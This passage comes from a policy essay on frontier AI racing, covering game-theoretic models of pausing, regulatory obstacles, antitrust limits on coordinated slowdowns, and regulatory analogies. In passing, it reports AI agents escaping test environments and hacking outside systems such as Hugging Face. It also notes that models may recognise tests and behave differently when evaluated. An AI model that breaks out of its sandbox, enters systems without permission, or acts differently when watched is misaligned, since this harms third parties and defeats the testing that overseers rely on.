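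The cancellation depends on a strong assumption that somebody always releases the system, since Tan compares only being first with being second. If there were a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, waiting would save a player 10% of its $50 billion expected loss, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, a high enough cost of disaster turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game where mutual restraint is stable. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that each side should expect the other to accelerate. Whether that is true depends on the rival and can't be settled with algebra.

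### Stopping when a rival can see it

If firms can watch each other, fear of ruin restrains them more than Tan's model suggests. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and each can stop only once. Further development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but using existing technology carries no such risk.

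When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from better technology, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, a firm can stop first knowing that its rival will follow, because the rival, now alone in front, has less to gain from pulling further ahead than to lose in a disaster. Both firms therefore stop, though sometimes later than they would have if they could have set a joint limit.

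Stopping is harder when a firm's rival is slow to learn that it has stopped. Until the rival notices, the firm loses ground and remains exposed to the disaster its rival may cause. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

How slowly news of a stop must travel to sustain endless racing depends on the firms' profits, the discount rate and the hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, read as yearly rates, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, the discount rate is 10% and the hazard is 100% (about a 63% chance of disaster within a year). Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. At a hazard of 60%, the limit is seven years. With hazards this high, news that takes years to arrive can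 still rule out endless racing, provided that each firm is sure the other is rational.

They may not be sure. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might face a rival that will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. If news takes two years on average in the same illustration, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
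- Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may both stop at once or may race until disaster.
- Above about 17%, stopping first is worth the gamble, and endless racing between two rational firms becomes less and less likely as trust rises.

In the illustration, even these modest levels of trust are enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If the hazard were lower, the firms would need more trust.

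Finding out sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms end a race. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, both firms can still stop on an agreed date, because waiting to check would take too long. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, it is worth stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

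Tan sees a different danger in transparency. Proof that a rival is years from release would give the leader time for safety testing, but a company that learns its rival is about to release might rush out an unsafe system of its own. More openness therefore might not always reduce risk.

### Pacing at the speed of safety research

Developers can also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

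Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace at speed g, they face no danger and their profits grow at g(a − b). With a discount rate of r, each firm is worth

1 / [r − g(a − b)]

for every dollar of current profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at a − b, but a disaster may end them. Let h be the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing one. Each firm is then worth

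1 / [r − (a − b) + h].

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when r − g(a − b) is no greater than r − (a − b) + h, which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

If g is 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both pace. The firms are therefore better off pacing only if the effective hazard exceeds 0.10 a year, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year.

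This does not by itself mean that they will pace, because neither firm can choose for both. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses the growth from its own progress and gets no relief from its rival's. It gives up (1 − g)a, or 25 percentage points of profit growth, in return for a period of safety. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard reaches 0.25:

| Effective hazard per year | Which is worth more to the firms | Equilibria when each sees the other's progress at once |
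|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Both racing | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Both pacing | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Both pacing | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, firms can lose considerable value by failing to coordinate. With a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 30%, each firm is worth 5 times its current profit if both pace and 4 times if both race.

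Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs drop to 0.04 and 0.10. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, firms that pause must give up growth for a long time and remain in danger while they wait. The leader may then prefer to keep racing, and firms might reject an agreement that they would have kept to if it had come earlier.

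### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model by supposing that each firm sees the other's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm can cheat during that delay and build up a lead, which it keeps once its rival finds out and starts racing.

If the hazard is too low for joint pacing to be worthwhile, no degree of openness will sustain it. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The following limits come from solving their equations with the values used above, including the 30% discount rate and a constant hazard above the threshold:

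| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |

Hidden progress does the most damage to pacing agreements when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A few months of secrecy are then enough to undo an agreement both firms want. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators such as METR. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators would help in this way only if rivals learned something from the evaluators' findings.

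### The harm that trust between firms does not fix

When both firms race at a hazard of 0.15, each earns less than it would if both paced. Neither would want to break away if it could see that the other was pacing, so this is a coordination failure that assurance can fix.

At a hazard of 0.05, the same two firms would agree to race even if they trusted each other completely, because their profits grow quickly enough to make up for the risk to themselves. The harm to everybody else is an externality, which coordination between the firms does not remove. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any social losses into account.

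The running example gives a rough idea of how large the difference could be. Suppose the two firms are worth $500 billion each, and racing adds about 10 percentage points to their growth, or $100 billion a year. If users again gain $1.50 for every dollar the firms gain, the total benefit of racing is $250 billion a year. A disaster would cost the firms $1 trillion and outsiders $10 trillion. Society would be better off with pacing at any hazard above about 2.3% a year, but the firms would prefer it only above 10%. Between those two figures, only a fee, a liability or a rule could slow the firms down, because they would rather race even if they could monitor and trust each other.

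Tan's 2D has the same limitation, and so does the word "cooperation" in most of this literature. It means cooperation among the companies.

### More than two developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the race comes from the contest for customers and how much from the danger companies impose on one another. In the paper's model, each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A disaster at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain, so if there are three companies, each counts only a third of the danger it creates.

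Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard over the period of rapid development before a company would accept it. Under a rule that binds all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. If they chose separately but speed didn't affect who won the prize, the figure would be 0.0075. When speed does affect who wins, it is 0.083. In this scenario, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the work to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

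Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies spend half their computing power on research. The results are not estimates of the real danger, and the contest looks dominant partly because Gan set its strength this way. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario, and the danger that companies impose on one another explains the rest.

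The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one firm slowed to the pace that a common rule would set for all three, its two rivals would cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. This supports the claim that one firm's commitment can slow its rivals, but suggests that the effect is limited. Rivals may even speed up if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

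Extra safety work would also reduce the risk less than it could, because companies would offset part of the gain by racing faster. In Gan's model, if every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Publishing every discovery immediately would reduce the risk much more, since no company could then get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some discoveries private, and the model leaves out the foreign rivals who would also read what they published.

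### What companies have done so far

Chief executives have said that they would slow down if their rivals did. They could say this in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. Only the choice of a firm that was confident its rival was pacing would show which game they are in.

Their actions are somewhat more informative. Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that people survive, will not slow the race because the winner still takes everything. Yet OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without waiting for a law. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have slowed down. But the breach was a small warning, and both delays were short. Fear of regulation or a wish to look responsible could explain the delays as well as fear of disaster could.

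The companies' joint agreement points the other way. The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. As Gan points out, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it could reduce risk by improving safety work, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so it may give them little of the assurance they would need in a stag hunt.

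The models generally assume that firms know how dangerous the race is and agree about it. Real developers have no reliable measure of the risk, and their disagreement about it could matter more than any of the factors above. Suppose one firm thinks disaster is unlikely and sees the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while the other is more worried and sees those of the stag hunt. The first firm will race whatever the other does. The worried firm, knowing this, does better to race as well, and gets 3 instead of the 10 it would get if neither raced.

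Most of the models treat each firm as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. Employees who fear for their own lives may push for more caution than shareholders would, and a founder who wants to be remembered for building AGI may accept more risk. An agreement among more than two firms has more members who might break it, and a company outside the agreement could take the lead while the members slow down.

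## Why national regulation is hard

A national law can bind a company that refuses to join an agreement, at least within that country. The United States has the most scope to do this because most frontier developers are American, and it has already shown that it can restrain them. By June 2026 the Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). AI executives who had donated to help elect Trump, expecting him to leave AI alone, were by then asking for formal rules. They found the administration's improvised rules worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

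The US government has power over AI companies, but it has no standing law specifying what developers must do before training or releasing a dangerous model. Any government would face most of the same obstacles to writing a good law.

### What officials cannot see

To regulate a release well, officials have to know how dangerous the model is, and the developer knows more about that than they do. Suppose half of all new models carry a 1% chance of the disaster in the running example and the other half carry a 0.1% chance. Releasing a safer model leaves society $40 billion better off, and releasing a more dangerous one leaves it $50 billion worse off. If officials can't tell them apart, approving every model costs society an average of $5 billion per release, while banning them all gains nothing. A reliable test would let officials approve only the safer half, for an average gain of $20 billion.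 But the developer earns $20 billion from either kind, so a company with a more dangerous model would benefit if officials mistook it for a safer one.

Companies sometimes keep bad news to themselves. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The public learned of the warnings from that report, after the harm had occurred.

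Officials also need people who can understand what a company shows them. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes the US government's failure to recruit and retain technical experts. Ignorance can make a government too strict as well as too lax. One source quoted in the article thought officials might have avoided the export controls if they had had a standard way to judge how serious a jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) is.

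Regulators in most industries know less than the companies they regulate. The usual answer is to put the burden of proof on the company, which must produce the evidence or stay off the market. A law can also protect employees who report dangers and give outside evaluators a right of access. These measures uncover what a company is hiding, but they are much less useful against dangers the company itself hasn't discovered.

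### Rules that arrive late

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in the two years a law might take to write and bring into force. A law drafted for systems that could finish a one-hour task would first apply to systems that could finish a 64-hour one.

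The European Union's AI Act shows how legislation can lag behind AI development. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them a year later, more than five years after its proposal. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

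Legislators can reduce the delay by writing a broad duty and letting officials update the details. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. But this flexibility leaves companies less sure what they will have to do next year, and they can lobby over every revision.

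### Companies that can leave

A developer may move if obeying a country's rules costs more than relocating. Suppose a rule halves the danger of the work done under it, but a third of the work moves abroad. The total danger falls by a third if the work that moves is as dangerous as before. If moving makes that work twice as dangerous, the total doesn't fall at all.

A government can make relocation pointless by regulating sales. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and few developers would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid some testing and paperwork. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

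Rules on sales do little about a model that causes harm before anyone sells it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, a European rule about releases would have applied too late to prevent it. The country where a developer does its research is better placed to prevent such accidents, which puts more of the responsibility on the United States. A developer's threat to leave would also have the most force there, though data centres are much harder to move than engineers.

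OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco more than a year after California passed a safety law for frontier developers. But the law requires little of them, so this is only weak evidence that they would stay under a strict one.

### Who pays for a rule and who benefits

Blocking the 1% release in the running example would cost one developer $20 billion and spare outsiders an expected loss of $100 billion, or $12.50 each. The developer can easily justify paying for lobbyists, but no individual outsider can. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group would lose more in total. Outsiders also have trouble noticing what they gain from a rule, since nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented.

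Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. These sums are tiny compared with a $20 billion profit. They are also a poor measure of opposition to regulation, because Anthropic lobbies for some regulation.

Personal access to the president may matter more. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that technology billionaires persuaded Trump in May 2026 to back away from an executive order on AI. David Sacks attended official briefings on the order although he was no longer formally Trump's AI adviser. Trump did sign an order on June 2. Its main provision is a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Seventeen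 months earlier, Trump had revoked a Biden order that placed requirements on developers. It isn't clear how much the lobbying changed the final text.

Voters can overcome a well-organised industry when they feel the effects themselves. Much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI, according to Fortune. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate it in September, although the process might be slow. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned the cost of electricity, and described that measure as "relatively toothless". This fits Olson's theory well, because households see what they pay for electricity every month but have never seen a similar charge for catastrophic risk.

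### Officials who doubt the danger and want the technology

An official who accepts the 1% estimate would block the release, while one who accepts 0.1% would allow it. Both may be honest, and they can't use past disasters to determine which estimate is right.

The industry is divided too, so a politician who would rather do nothing can find a prominent executive who agrees. In September OpenAI's chief scientist said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up its models at maximum speed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the fear of runaway AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

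People who disagree about how many new models are dangerous can still agree on testing them, provided someone can build a reliable test. An official who believes that only one new model in twenty is of the dangerous kind would expect approving everything to gain society an average of $35.5 billion per release. A reliable test would raise that average to $38 billion by identifying the dangerous models so they could be blocked, so even this optimist should support a test that costs less than $2.5 billion per release.

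Governments have their own reasons to want AI quickly. They hope for growth and tax revenue, use AI in public services, and expect it to decide future wars. The same administration may therefore promote AI developers, buy from them and regulate them. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split its functions between two agencies in 1974. An independent AI regulator might help in the same way, though it couldn't do much if the president and Congress both wanted speed above everything else.

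Wanting AI for defence does not have to mean leaving developers alone, since an army gains little from agents that ignore instructions.

### Washington in September 2026

These obstacles appeared together in September. On September 10, Trump dismissed fears of extinction. After Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Musk agreed, reporters asked Trump on September 13 about slowing down. He replied that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

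The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Boak reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. He was arguing for discretion over rules. A president can act faster than a legislature, and can stop one company without burdening the rest. But developers can't plan around unannounced decisions, and the protection lasts only as long as the president stays interested.

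Congress did not fill the gap. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought it was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

On September 29, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical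 risks, and keeps the models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The other three layers are an internal team that checks these controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety. The clause about hacking followed a series of incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

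Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new legal requirements, although its text allows that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. These descriptions are compatible but imply different next steps.

The accord could still improve safety. A board that receives a critical audit has trouble claiming later that it didn't know. A company that falsely told customers it had complied might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. But a company can comply and still release a dangerous model, because the accord sets no level of risk at which work must stop. Voluntary promises have also been fragile. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and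 the executive order that built on them lasted 15 months.

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the result to leave America's patchwork of state laws in place, but think it could bring tougher oversight and a federal standard. Congress had not passed one by early December. A new bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

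### Why companies may not agree to slow down

If the US government won't set a pace for AI development, the companies might agree on one. Such an agreement might be illegal without an antitrust waiver, and Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because companies that jointly produce less can charge more. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause could look much the same to a court, since rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models.

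The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract to pause together, but if each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with a shared auditor that runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

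In the models of racing, companies are more likely to stop if they make firm commitments, watch one another and punish cheating. But these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A court that applied the rule of reason might reject the safety argument too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that courts might be kinder to AI companies, since the people at risk are mostly outsiders. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation. A plaintiff who wins collects three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.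 If a pause cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, for example, the companies would owe $600 million once damages were tripled. They could afford that, but an injunction that ended the pause might do more harm to safety than the damages would.

The first lawsuit came within days of Amodei's essay. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they based the complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public agreement with a rival's essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, especially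 since each company may have had its own reasons for caution, but the suit still gives executives a reason to say less to one another.

The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbyists want a law that would limit competition. So the companies may jointly ask for a law that slows all of them down, but they may not agree with each other to slow down while they wait for it.

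Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). When companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao, who want stronger leadership from Washington, call the request "a ruse" in *How to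 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but unproven. A company that sincerely wanted a slower pace would prefer a law, and might ask for an exemption in case no law passed. Both would also suit a company that only wanted less competition, so we can't tell from the requests alone which kind of company is making them.

Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether antitrust law can already accommodate safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needs special protection. The answer probably differs by activity, because companies can share a method for testing models and remain free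 to compete, but agreeing on a release date restricts competition between them.

A broad antitrust exemption would be hard to justify because it would cover price-fixing as readily as cooperation on safety. Felstead also opposes one, and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the FTC could provide part of this through guidance. In February 2026 they began a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, welcomed the inquiry, arguing that collaboration can sometimes increase competition. But guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

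Congress has created narrow antitrust protections before. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and gives those who follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment during the pandemic. Under an agreement of that kind, officials would be present at the companies' discussions and could end the agreement.

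In Felstead's view, the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. A company that obeys the statute isn't conspiring with its competitors, so antitrust law is an obstacle only to private substitutes for regulation. If a government refuses to pass a statute or grant an antitrust exemption, any company that slows down must do so alone, which even Anthropic expects to achieve little.

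### The laws in force

California and the European Union have binding rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to models trained with more than | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep models secure |
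| Reporting | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and penalises companies that break theirs. Officials therefore don't need to know enough to write the rules themselves, and the frameworks can change as fast as the technology. But companies have a reason to keep their promises vague, because they can be penalised only for breaking commitments they made. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.005% of the $20 billion profit in the running example, so the law works mainly through publicity and the information it gives courts, employees and journalists.

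The European fine is much larger. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. That is still less than a tenth of the $20 billion. But the Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost far more than the fine.

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing AI laws, but these state laws may not last. Congress can pre-empt them by passing a federal law that replaces them, and AI companies complain about the cost of meeting different rules in different states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by order. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remains a proposal.

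The bills in Congress offer national standards in exchange for limits on state laws. A draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

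Replacing SB 53 with mandatory audits could well be an improvement. But pre-empting the states without a strong federal standard would remove most of the binding safety law that American developers now face at home, and end the state experiments that show legislators which rules work.

The United Kingdom has no comparable law, although the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which has built up the kind of technical staff that the US government struggled to keep. The institute tests frontier models before and after release with the companies' consent, but it can't fine a developer or stop a release.

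### What regulators of aircraft, medicines and reactors had

Governments gained control of other dangerous technologies despite the same gap in knowledge and the same lobbying, so these obstacles can be overcome. But that success depended on conditions that only partly hold for AI.

Early American airlines and aircraft makers supported federal regulation in 1926 because they thought the public wouldn't fly in large numbers without it. The people at risk were largely their customers, so regulation helped sell tickets. AI developers have less commercial reason to support a rule that protects people who never use AI, because it wins them few customers.

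Aircraft also crash one at a time, so investigators can recover the wreckage and find the cause, and regulators can ground every other plane of the same design. This system still fails when the regulator depends too much on the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 before regulators grounded it. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more.

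Drug regulation is the closest match for the problem of hidden information. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA doesn't need to know more than the company, because clinical trials produce evidence that both can read. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the FDA can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar people.

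Running an AI model 3,000 times gives less assurance than a drug trial. Patients in a trial react to a drug much as later patients will, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it. A drug also stays the same after approval, while developers keep updating their models and customers connect them to new tools. A drug company can contain most of the danger by limiting the trial, but an AI system might escape during a safety test.

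The FDA's experience also gives opponents of regulation some support. Officials take the blame when a drug they approved kills people, but rarely when people die waiting for a drug they delayed, so they have a reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator with the power to block releases might become too cautious for the same reason, even though politicians now lean away from caution.

Nuclear power, like AI, put third parties at risk from the beginning, but private companies had little power to resist control because no private nuclear industry existed yet. The American government invented the technology in secret, and a 1946 law gave it ownership of nearly all the material that could fuel a reactor. Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954, but they had to apply for a licence. The government was loosening control it already had, whereas with AI it would have to take control from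 some of the world's most valuable companies.

A nuclear reactor is easier to regulate because it is large, immobile and useless without uranium. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and the data centres that house them, which governments can license or inspect, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy.

Congress strengthened drug regulation in response to disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Garekar's forecast that Congress will wait for a major AI incident fits this history. The breach of Hugging Face led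 to a voluntary accord but no federal statute. A larger accident might lead to a law, if it were small enough for the government to recover.

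## Whether countries can agree, and what the record on greenhouse gases shows

Even a government that regulated AI perfectly in its own citizens' interest would allow too much risk, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on foreigners. Suppose the developer in the running example is American, and Americans account for a quarter of the users' benefit and a quarter of the outsiders' losses. The United States then gains the developer's $20 billion and $7.5 billion of the users' benefit, against an expected loss of $25 billion. The release therefore has an expected net benefit of $2.5 billion for the United States, even though it has an expected net loss of $50 billion for the world as a whole.

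The countries that bear the rest of the loss have no vote in Washington, so they would need a treaty. Climate change has the same problem. A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself while the whole world shares the benefit, and no world government can force countries to take part. Countries have negotiated over greenhouse gases for more than 30 years and emissions are still near their record high, so many people expect a treaty on AI to fail too.

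In an early comparison with climate change and nuclear disarmament, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) wrote in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that global cooperation on both had been very difficult, and that a single nation's refusal to cooperate on AGI might lead to catastrophe. Their survey, first issued in 2013, collected other people's arguments, so the parallel may be older. They noted that cooperation on AGI is harder because the first country to build it could gain an immense economic and military advantage, so limits in one country might encourage others to speed up. They still supported regulation, because many other technologies had come under international rules and an arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes.

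### What Kyoto and Paris achieved

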